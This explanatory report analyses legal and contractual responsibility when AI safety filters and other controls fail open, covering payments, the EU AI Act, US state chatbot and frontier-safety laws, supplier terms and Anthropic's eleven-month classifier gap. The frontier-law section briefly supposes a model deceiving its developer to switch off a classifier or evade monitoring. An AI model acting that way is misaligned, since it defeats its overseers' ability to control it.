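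For instant payments in euros, EU law avoids much of the problem of screening outages by requiring banks to screen their own customers instead of each payment. A bank has ten seconds to complete an instant payment, which leaves little time to investigate a possible match. Since January 2025, euro-area banks have had to check their customers against the EU's asset-freezing lists at least once a day and immediately after any change to the lists. A brief outage therefore matters only if it delays the daily screening or coincides with a change to the lists.

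### Payments that go through without the usual check

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal normally sends a request through a card network to the customer's bank. If the bank doesn't answer in time, Visa or Mastercard can approve or refuse the payment on its behalf, which both networks call "stand-in processing". The bank agrees the limits beforehand, such as a maximum amount per purchase and number of purchases per day, and it normally remains responsible for whatever the network approves. Unlike the trading and sanctions rules, these arrangements explicitly set out what should happen during an outage.

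EU law assigns losses in a similar way when somebody omits "strong customer authentication", a check that uses at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Under the 2015 payment services directive, if the customer's bank doesn't require the check, the customer bears none of the resulting loss unless they acted fraudulently. If the shop or the shop's bank fails to accept the check, it has to compensate the customer's bank. The reason for the omission doesn't matter, so a bank can't pass the loss to its customer even if a broken server caused the omission.

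| What is missing | What limits the loss | Who normally pays for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank doesn't answer, and the network approves the payment | Limits the bank agreed with the network | The customer's bank |
| The shop is offline, accepts the card and requests approval later | Any limit the shop sets | The shop, if the bank then refuses |
| A contactless payment has no PIN (EU) | €50 per payment, and either €150 in total or five payments in a row | The customer's bank |
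| The customer's bank doesn't require strong authentication | Any limit the bank sets | The customer's bank |
| The shop or its bank doesn't accept strong authentication | Any limit the customer's bank sets | The shop or its bank |

Paying for the loss doesn't make it lawful to skip the check. EU rules exempt certain payments, including small ones, but not payments made during an outage of the authentication system. Under one exemption, a payment company may skip strong authentication for low-risk online card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13 per cent, or up to €500 if the rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent. A company that exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using that exemption. EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for the directive in November 2025, but it has a long transition period, so these rules still govern payments in late 2026.

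Card payments can tolerate some failing open because the losses are bounded, priced and assigned beforehand. Suppose a bank is down for an hour and the network approves 20,000 purchases on its behalf, averaging €40 each, with a limit of €100. If 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent and the frauds are of average size, the bank loses €800. Its fees on the purchases, which EU law caps at 0.2 per cent for consumer debit cards, could bring in up to €1,600. If criminals notice the outage, and fraud rises tenfold with every fraudulent purchase at the limit, the bank loses €20,000. The bank can calculate this loss in advance and lower the limit if the loss is too high.

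The break-even rule gives the same answer. At normal fraud rates, approving an unchecked purchase costs the bank at most 10 cents on average (€100 divided by 1,000). Refusing an honest customer at a supermarket till probably costs more, since the customer may start using another bank's card.

Assigning the loss beforehand also avoids an argument about whose check failed. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The customer doesn't need to prove which bank should have spotted the fraud. A similar rule could work between a developer and a deployer whose safety checks both missed a fraudulent refund.

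It would work less well for most of what a chatbot tells people. The appliance shop can cap each refund at £100, but the pharmacy can't cap the harm from one wrong answer about a dose. A bank can refund €40 in full, but no payment fully repairs an injury. The injured person may also have no contract with either company.

### Security controls for US government systems

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to US federal agencies and, through contracts, to many of their suppliers. Its general controls on failure let each agency define the safe state, but SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", requires agencies to prevent their systems from entering an insecure state when a device at a system's boundary, such as a firewall or gateway, fails.

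An AI gateway that screens incoming messages for attacks would probably count as a boundary device. A filter that removes rude words from replies probably wouldn't, so SC-24, "Fail in Known State", would matter more for it. Under SC-24, the agency has to specify which failures are covered, what state the system enters and what information it preserves. The agency could specify "continue without the filter" as that state, but a fail-open design that nobody knew about would not be acceptable.

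NIST includes both controls only in its standard set for high-impact systems, where a security failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. None of its standard sets includes SI-17, which covers fail-safe procedures, so an agency has to choose to add it. A senior official, called the authorizing official, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and answers for that decision within the government. The catalogue gives members of the public no right to compensation.

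### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest operating rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Under the article, redundancy can provide this resilience and may include "backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore optional, and the article doesn't specify a safe state or require a system to stop when a filter breaks. The provider, usually the developer, is responsible for the design.

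Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This comes closer to requiring a service to fail closed, but the duty depends on what the deployer has reason to know, so a silent failure may not trigger it until someone notices. A deployer could also argue that a short outage of a minor filter doesn't create enough risk.

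A provider can remove much of that doubt by writing "do not operate while the output check is unavailable" in the manual, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A deployer that kept operating would then breach the Act even if nobody was hurt. Either company can be fined for breaching its duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Compensation for injuries comes from other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive.

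Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report an outage to the authorities only if it leads to a "serious incident". The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report, 10 if someone died, and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was widespread. If a screening tool ran without its bias check for a week and nobody's rights were violated, the provider would not have to report it.

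Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amendments as Regulation 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter.

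Even then, the high-risk rules won't cover most customer-service chatbots. The appliance shop could let its bot answer questions while all its filters were down without breaching Article 15 or 26.

### Companion chatbots without their self-harm check

California and New York have gone further for "companion" chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. In both states, operators may offer these chatbots only if they have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. California's SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. A second California law, SB 1119, adds protections for children. It is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

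| Law | Applies from | What the operator must have | Who can take it to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | A protocol in the companion that makes reasonable efforts to detect self-harm and refer the user to help | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer the user to help, with details published online | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
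| California's Adam's Law | 1 July 2027 for the crisis protocol | A documented crisis response protocol, if children can use the chatbot | Public prosecutors, for up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one; a harmed child, for actual damages |

Neither state's law mentions outages. If the classifier that detects messages about self-harm crashes and the chatbot keeps running, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the service has to stop.

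The argument for stopping a chatbot during an outage starts with the wording of California's law. According to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must prevent a chatbot from engaging with users "unless the operator maintains a protocol" for preventing self-harm content. A protocol that can't currently prevent anything looks unmaintained. An earlier draft, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, allowed the chatbot to operate if the operator "has implemented" a protocol, which could be done once, whereas maintaining one is a continuing task. New York's wording also supports stopping. As quoted in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), it is unlawful to provide an AI companion unless the companion itself "contains" the protocol, which must include detecting what users express. A companion whose classifier has failed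 may not contain such a protocol.

The opposing argument is that a protocol is a procedure. A hospital still maintains its fire protocol while an electrician repairs an alarm. SB 243 requires operators to publish details of the protocol, which makes more sense for a procedure than for a running piece of software. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a state licensing body, summarised the law as a duty "to maintain a protocol", without mentioning a duty to stop. New York requires only "reasonable efforts". Under the strict reading, a two-second timeout would also make the whole service unlawful for two seconds.

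The official summaries don't settle the matter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes SB 243 on one page as requiring companies to "establish protocols" and on the next as forbidding engagement unless they maintain a protocol. The committee's staff were probably not thinking about outages. The change from "has implemented" to "maintains" is also weak evidence, since the drafters may have had other reasons. The legislature could have clarified the condition when it passed Adam's Law, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) repeats it word for word.

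A court will probably consider how long the outage lasted and what the operator knew. An operator that learned of the crash at 2 a.m. and left the chatbot running until noon would struggle to show that it was maintaining a protocol or making reasonable efforts. One whose software missed a message during a two-second gap would have a much better case. For outages in between, the operator's case would be stronger if its protocol already covered the failure and staff followed it.

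While the classifier is down, an operator could stop the chatbot from generating replies and show every user a prewritten message with a crisis line's number. Everyone who needs the referral would then get it, and no generated text could encourage self-harm, so this fail-soft design should satisfy both readings. It is also kinder to someone in crisis than an error page. It requires the operator to notice the outage and to keep the prewritten message on a system that doesn't depend on the classifier.

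Adam's Law leaves a different gap because its duty to act arises when an operator "determines" that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators must then alert parents, but can also meet this duty by connecting the child to a crisis helpline. If the classifier is down, the operator may not make that determination, so the duty would not arise. A family would have to rely instead on the operator's broader duty to implement a protocol that reduces any material risk of the chatbot promoting self-harm.

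Adam's Law does provide a clear safe state for age checks. An operator must determine each user's age or give all users the main protections for children. If its age check fails, it can keep the service running by treating everyone as a child. Adults temporarily lose some features, but children stay protected. The other companion provisions don't provide such a clear safe state.

The possible penalties would differ widely if a self-harm check failed silently for seven days on a chatbot with 2,000 child users. New York could seek up to $105,000, based on the maximum of $15,000 a day given in Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors could seek up to $10 million for a negligent violation if the court counted all 2,000 children as affected, but the law doesn't define "affected", and the court could choose a much smaller number. Under SB 243,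 no user could claim damages if the outage injured nobody. If someone was hurt, a breach of any of these laws might also be evidence of negligence in an ordinary lawsuit.

State AI laws face some uncertainty because a presidential order challenges them. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order doesn't have the same force as an act of Congress in overriding state law.

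### Frontier-safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 is already in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

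Suppose an engineer's mistake disables such a developer's biological-weapons classifier for three hours, and the model answers 40 questions that it should have refused. Under either law, the developer has to report a "critical safety incident". The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
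- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The three-hour gap is none of these unless a catastrophe follows. If the model had switched off the classifier by deceiving its developer, the same gap might be reportable even if nobody was hurt, because the cause matters more than how many dangerous answers got out.

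The gap could still break the law if it breached the developer's own safety framework, which both states require large developers to publish and follow. If the developer committed to screening every conversation for biological-weapons requests, three unscreened hours look like a breach. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", it has a good defence. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's text omits those words, so vague promises may be harder to defend in New York. Neither law explicitly requires developers to state in the framework what happens when a safeguard fails. Promising to fail closed would give the authorities a specific commitment to enforce, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to leave it out.

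Statements made during an outage can also create liability. Both laws prohibit a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, but they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knows its classifier is down shouldn't keep telling customers that all its safeguards are running.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both require them within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue under it. It also preserves a developer's right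 to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and an obvious example would be a deployer that had bypassed the developer's classifier.

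## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer by contract

Few of these laws specify how a developer and a deployer should share the cost when a safety control fails. The split usually depends on their contract, and most deployers click to accept the developer's standard terms. Those terms cover fees, ownership and copyright in detail, but barely address what happens when a filter stops working.

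### Why an unfiltered answer counts as uptime

A service-level agreement sets out how often a supplier's service should work. If the supplier misses the target, the customer can claim a service credit, a partial refund that usually comes off a later bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, dated October 2023, sets a monthly target of 99.9 per cent for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A request counts as failed only if it returns a 500 error, the code for a server fault. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, updated in June 2026, sets 99.5 per cent for most Gemini models. Google counts any error code from 500 to 599, but only when more than 5 per cent of requests fail for at least five consecutive minutes.

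Neither agreement includes a target for the safety filter. If a filter is down and the model answers anyway, the deployer normally receives a success code, as with Microsoft's filter, so the unfiltered answer counts as uptime.

This gives suppliers a small financial reason to fail open. Suppose a deployer pays $50,000 a month and the supplier's filter is down for ten hours. The supplier owes no credit if the filter fails open. If it fails closed and every request returns a 500 error, uptime for a 30-day month falls to 98.6 per cent, and both Amazon's and Google's terms give a 25 per cent credit, or $12,500.

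When Google's built-in safety filter failed on 27 February 2026, it stopped the service. This filter is separate from Model Armor, which Google skips when it is unavailable. According to the incident report copied in Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), a configuration change disrupted the filtering service behind all Gemini models, and many requests returned errors for almost two hours. Customers with reserved capacity mostly got 503 errors, which count towards downtime under the current SLA, while pay-as-you-go customers mostly got 429 errors ("too many requests"), which don't. Even if every minute of the outage had counted, uptime for the month would have been 99.7 per cent, too high for a credit.

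OpenAI and Anthropic promise less to ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9 per cent uptime to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no uptime target and provide the service "as available".

The wording of a credit clause can matter more than the size of the credit. Google makes credits the customer's only remedy for a missed uptime target. A broken filter doesn't count as a missed target, so this clause shouldn't prevent a deployer from seeking another remedy for it. Amazon makes credits the only remedy for any "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide Bedrock, unless the main agreement provides otherwise. If an unfiltered answer counts as "non-performance", the deployer's only remedy is a credit, which it can't get because there was no 500 error.

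### Caps and indemnities

A deployer with a larger loss has to rely on the supplier's general terms. These usually include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues it.

OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The cap in the table comes from that version, but the warranty and indemnities come from the version OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's terms to June 2025. AWS last updated its customer agreement in June 2026.

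| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None | None |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the services at fault |
| Exception for gross negligence | Yes | Only if the law requires it | Only if the law requires it |
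| Lawsuits the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits the deployer covers | Those related to its application, its inputs or the model's outputs | Those related to its or its users' inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Those concerning its or its users' use of the service |

Microsoft and Google have long used twelve-month caps in their general cloud terms too.

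If an unfiltered answer injures someone, none of the three indemnities in the table requires the supplier to defend the deployer, and the deployer may have to defend the supplier. Under OpenAI's wording, an injury caused by the pharmacy's assistant is plainly related to the pharmacy's application. Under Anthropic's wording, a claim about a reply to a customer's question is arguably "related to" the question. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own breach, wilful misconduct or violation of law, but the exclusion doesn't list ordinary negligence. The caps don't apply to indemnities, so the deployer's duty to cover the supplier has no upper limit.

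OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation. A deployer can enforce that promise, but such a promise also protects a supplier that documents how its service can fail. If the supplier states that a filter checks every reply, an unchecked reply may breach the contract. If the supplier warns that replies go out unfiltered during an outage, as Microsoft does, an unchecked reply during an outage is consistent with the documentation.

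A supplier may also argue that the deployer used the service for the wrong purpose. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A pharmacy whose assistant answers questions about doses would have to respond to that argument before anyone discussed the filter.

Some deployers have more than one supplier. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that Anthropic itself sells the Claude models available there, under its own terms. A deployer that adds one of Amazon's filters has to work out which company's control failed before it knows which liability cap applies. The cap can also be much smaller than the deployer expects. If Amazon's filter costs $1,000 a month and counts as a separate service, the cap for its failure is $12,000, however much the deployer spends on the model.

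### A $3 million claim

Suppose the pharmacy pays its supplier $50,000 a month. The supplier's output filter fails, a customer follows dangerous dosing advice, and the pharmacy has to pay her $3 million. If the supplier also missed its uptime target that month, a 10 per cent credit would give the pharmacy $5,000, or one six-hundredth of the claim.

The twelve-month cap is $600,000, so the pharmacy normally bears at least $2.4 million of the loss. It could easily recover less than the cap, because it has to show that the supplier broke a promise or was negligent, and that the loss was "direct". OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all exclude indirect or consequential losses, and lawyers often disagree about whether money paid to an injured third party falls under that exclusion.

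| What happens | Supplier pays | Pharmacy bears |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is liable and the loss is direct | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| The same, but the pharmacy became a customer only three months ago | $150,000 | $2.85 million |
| The loss is indirect, or the supplier broke no promise and wasn't negligent | Nothing | $3 million |
| The same, and the pharmacy must also cover the supplier's $400,000 legal bill | Nothing | $3.4 million |
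| The supplier was grossly negligent, and this lifts both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses | $3 million | Nothing |

The contract divides the loss only between the developer and the deployer. It generally doesn't bind an injured outsider, who may still be able to sue either of them.

### Microsoft's copyright commitment

Suppliers do link one important promise to their filters, but it concerns copyright. Microsoft (2024) said it would defend commercial customers sued over the output of its AI services, and pay any judgment or settlement, if they had "used the guardrails and content filters" in its products. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what a customer has to do:

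- tell the model, in its standing instructions, to avoid infringing copyright
- test the application for copied material and keep the report
- for open-ended text, set the filters for protected text and for attempts to trick the model to block what they catch

A code generator's filter for protected code can be set to label copied code instead of blocking it, provided the customer complies with the licence the filter cites.

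Microsoft doesn't explain what happens if a filter fails through no act of the customer. For example, a news site might have every filter switched on when Microsoft's filter for protected text goes down for an hour. If the model reproduces most of a newspaper article during that hour, the newspaper could sue the site.

The news site has the better argument. Microsoft requires the filter to be "configured on", which describes a setting the customer controls. The site met that condition, and only Microsoft could have kept the filter running. It would also be odd to excuse Microsoft from its promise because its own equipment failed.

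Microsoft could reply that the commitment depends on the filters because they reduce infringing outputs, so it never agreed to cover unfiltered ones. It could also point to its rule that the commitment doesn't cover protected text that the asynchronous filter flags late (except code whose licence the customer follows). But that rule applies only to text the filter has flagged, so it doesn't exclude text generated while the filter is down. Read literally, the rule leaves a customer better off if the filter misses the article completely than if it flags the article ten seconds late. A court might not accept that result, but one argument for it is that the customer chose the asynchronous filter and didn't choose the outage.

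The conditions for the commitment don't include checking replies for Microsoft's "not filtered" error entry, so a site that never checked may still be covered. But a site would find it harder to blame Microsoft if it saw the entry and published the text anyway.

OpenAI's copyright indemnity is riskier for the customer because it doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filtering or safety feature. "Did not use" could literally include a feature that was unavailable, although "disabled" and "ignored" both describe something the customer does, which suggests that the customer has to be at fault. Passing on a reply marked as unchecked might well count as ignoring the feature.

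A deployer can prepare for this argument with little effort by saving a dated copy of its filter settings whenever they change, along with the filter result for each reply. Microsoft requires a customer who makes a claim to demonstrate compliance, and these records would show that the filter was on and that the fault was Microsoft's.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The most prominent current dispute over a liability cap after a security failure arose from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, its software that watches computers for attacks. The update caused harm by crashing customers' machines rather than by letting an attack through. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

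Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would leave Delta with at least 98 per cent of the loss. Delta sued in Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake), which it argued the cap didn't cover.

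In May 2025 the judge allowed Delta to pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of its fraud claim. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike blames much of the loss on Delta's own systems, pointing out that other airlines recovered much faster. At that stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or that the cap fails. But it does show that a supplier may have to defend a claim for the full amount despite a cap.

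The same argument would be easier under some AI contracts than others. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* records the same exception in the 2026 version. A deployer suing Anthropic or AWS would have to rely on the law governing the contract for such an exception. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a cap limit damages for wilful injury, as the state's supreme court confirmed in 2025. New York's highest court went further in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* and refused to let a fire-alarm company use its contract to limit liability for gross negligence.

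A filter that fails open as its manual describes is unlikely to meet that standard by itself. Sending an untested filter update to every customer at once seems closer to meeting it, and resembles what Delta alleged. Ignoring an alarm for weeks also seems closer, and resembles the morning when Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails.

### Clauses to negotiate

A deployer with enough bargaining power can ask the supplier to add terms about the filter. These might read as follows, with the numbers open to negotiation:

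1. If the filter gives no valid verdict within two seconds, the supplier will withhold the reply and return a 503 error, which counts as downtime.
2. If the supplier delivers a reply that the filter did not check, it will mark the reply in an agreed field, and it will not change that field without 90 days' notice.
3. The supplier will test the filter every day, and will notify the deployer within one hour of detecting a failure and again when the filter is working.
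4. The supplier will keep the time, request number and filter result of every request for 180 days, and will provide them within three days of a request.
5. For losses caused by a filter failure, including payments to injured people, the cap will be $5 million.
6. The supplier will hold at least $5 million of insurance that covers injuries caused by generative AI.

If the contract states what happens when the filter fails, the deployer can plan for it. A pharmacy that knows replies will stop can prepare a page with a telephone number. But one filter may serve thousands of customers, and some of them would rather have unchecked answers than none. A clause that requires replies to stop also turns every filter fault into downtime that the supplier has to pay for. Letting each customer choose the failure mode would solve the first problem, and a separate uptime target for the filter would help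 with the second.

A marker on each unchecked reply is much easier to agree on, since the supplier keeps its uptime and the deployer decides what to do with the reply. Microsoft already provides one. The clause should name the field that contains the marker, because code that checks the wrong place will miss it. But a marker also weakens the deployer's legal position, because a deployer that knowingly shows customers unchecked replies can't later say it was unaware of the outage.

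Suppliers can reasonably object to quick notice because early alerts are often wrong, and an email to thousands of customers could tell attackers that a filter is down while they can still take advantage. Suppliers can reduce the risk of alerting attackers by notifying a named contact at each deployer without describing what the filter would have caught. But an hour's delay may let a deployer send 10,000 unchecked replies instead of 100. The daily test matters because a supplier can only report failures that have been detected.

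Logs let the deployer find the people who received unchecked replies and prove which company's control failed. But the other side in a lawsuit can also use them, and keeping them may conflict with a supplier's promise to delete its customers' messages quickly. The fourth clause avoids most of the privacy problem by leaving the text out of the logs, since the deployer can match the log entries to its own records. Storage costs little because, at 200 bytes per request, 30 million requests a month take up about 6 gigabytes.

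Whether the cap should be higher is harder to settle. The deployer can argue that the supplier should pay for a fault only the supplier can prevent, and that a filter's price is unrelated to the harm it prevents. In the pharmacy example, a $5 million cap would cover the whole claim. If one customer in 2,000 had such a claim each year, the extra $2.4 million per claim would cost the supplier an average of $1,200 per customer a year, or 0.2 per cent of the pharmacy's annual fees.

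The supplier's main worry, which that average does not reflect, is that all its customers use the same filter. If one bad update led to similar claims from 500 of them, the extra cost would be $1.2 billion in one year. CrowdStrike's update shows how widely one fault can spread. A compromise is to raise each customer's cap but limit the total the supplier pays for any one incident. The deployer then has good protection against an isolated fault, but much less against one that affects many customers.

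### Insurance and its AI exclusions

A promise to pay $5 million is worth little from a start-up with $1 million in the bank, so the sixth clause requires the supplier to carry insurance. The deployer also needs its own insurance because it usually bears most of the loss.

General liability insurance, which many businesses buy to cover injuries to customers, may no longer cover those involving generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, which would probably include the pharmacy's $3 million claim. Because insurers can choose whether to add an exclusion, a business with a chatbot should check whether its renewed policy has one. Like the suppliers, insurers have reason to be cautious, because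 one fault in a popular model could lead to claims under thousands of policies at once.

Some insurers sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. A deployer should ask whether such a policy covers injuries or only financial losses, and whether it still pays if a safety control was down.

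An insurer might model that last condition on fire insurance. A common addition to US commercial property policies lists safeguards such as sprinklers and alarms. The insurer doesn't have to pay for a fire if the owner knew that a listed safeguard was impaired and didn't report it, or if the owner failed to keep a listed safeguard it controlled in working order. An owner who shuts off part of a sprinkler system because of a leak doesn't have to report this if they restore full protection within 48 hours. A similar clause for AI would give deployers a strong reason to detect and report outages. It could also leave a small shop uninsured because its supplier's filter had failed, unless the clause applied only to controls that the shop ran itself.

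### Why small deployers rarely get better terms

The appliance shop might pay $200 a month for its chatbot's model, which makes the cap $2,400. A lawyer charging $400 an hour would use up that amount in six hours. The supplier also has little to gain from negotiating, because it would have to review a special promise, and perhaps build software to keep it, for a customer who pays $2,400 a year.

Large customers can get different terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the cap for injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. Under those terms, the cap would no longer prevent the pharmacy from recovering the other $2.4 million, although it would still have to prove negligence. Some of the changes reflect special rules for government contracts, but OpenAI can evidently sell the service on such terms. Redress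 Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a global financial firm that obtained an SLA after a four-hour outage. Redress sells contract negotiation, so it has an interest in publicizing such cases.

Even standard uptime promises can be expensive. OpenAI charges $750 a day for one unit of reserved GPT-5.5 capacity, with a 30-day minimum, so the cheapest purchase for that model is $22,500. Promises about speed are similarly limited. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on the company's forum, an OpenAI employee wrote that these promises typically go to larger customers who work with the sales team. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in that mode.

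Changing supplier may not help much. According to stateofai.pages.dev, the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found in March 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 17 per cent promised their product would comply with its documentation. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the site is an anonymous compilation and its figure for Anthropic's cap doesn't match the current terms.

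A small deployer can get some of the same protection from its own code. It can choose a supplier that marks unchecked replies, withhold any reply with the marker, and keep its own log of filter results. The shop's £100 refund limit also reduces its possible loss and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. These measures don't make the supplier pay for an injury, but they make one less likely, and the log gives the shop evidence in a dispute over whose filter failed.

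## Noticing an outage and handling it

A deployer can withhold an unchecked reply or warn a customer only if someone knows the check didn't run. Starling Bank took years to notice that its sanctions screening was faulty. The best-documented silent failure of an AI safety classifier lasted eleven months at Anthropic, which disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

### Eleven months without a classifier

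In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers, which it uses to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, people vetted by outside vendors talk to a model and judge its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

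The cause was a flag, a marker on a request that changes how software handles it. Anthropic had meant this flag only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. In its previous risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The appliance shop's audit would also have missed its unscreened receipts if nobody had put file uploads on the list of routes.

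Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything people had typed during the gap and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

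The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against one careful attacker. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have produced some of the 378 transcripts, of which staff read only 30. Even if 35 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

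Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short. A security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic reasoned real help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,700 per person, so one person could have had many short conversations.

The finding rests on Anthropic's own review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different section for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

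Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it changed its February rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, supports that worry. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data had removed nothing for several model generations "without anyone noticing", because of a mistake in their settings.

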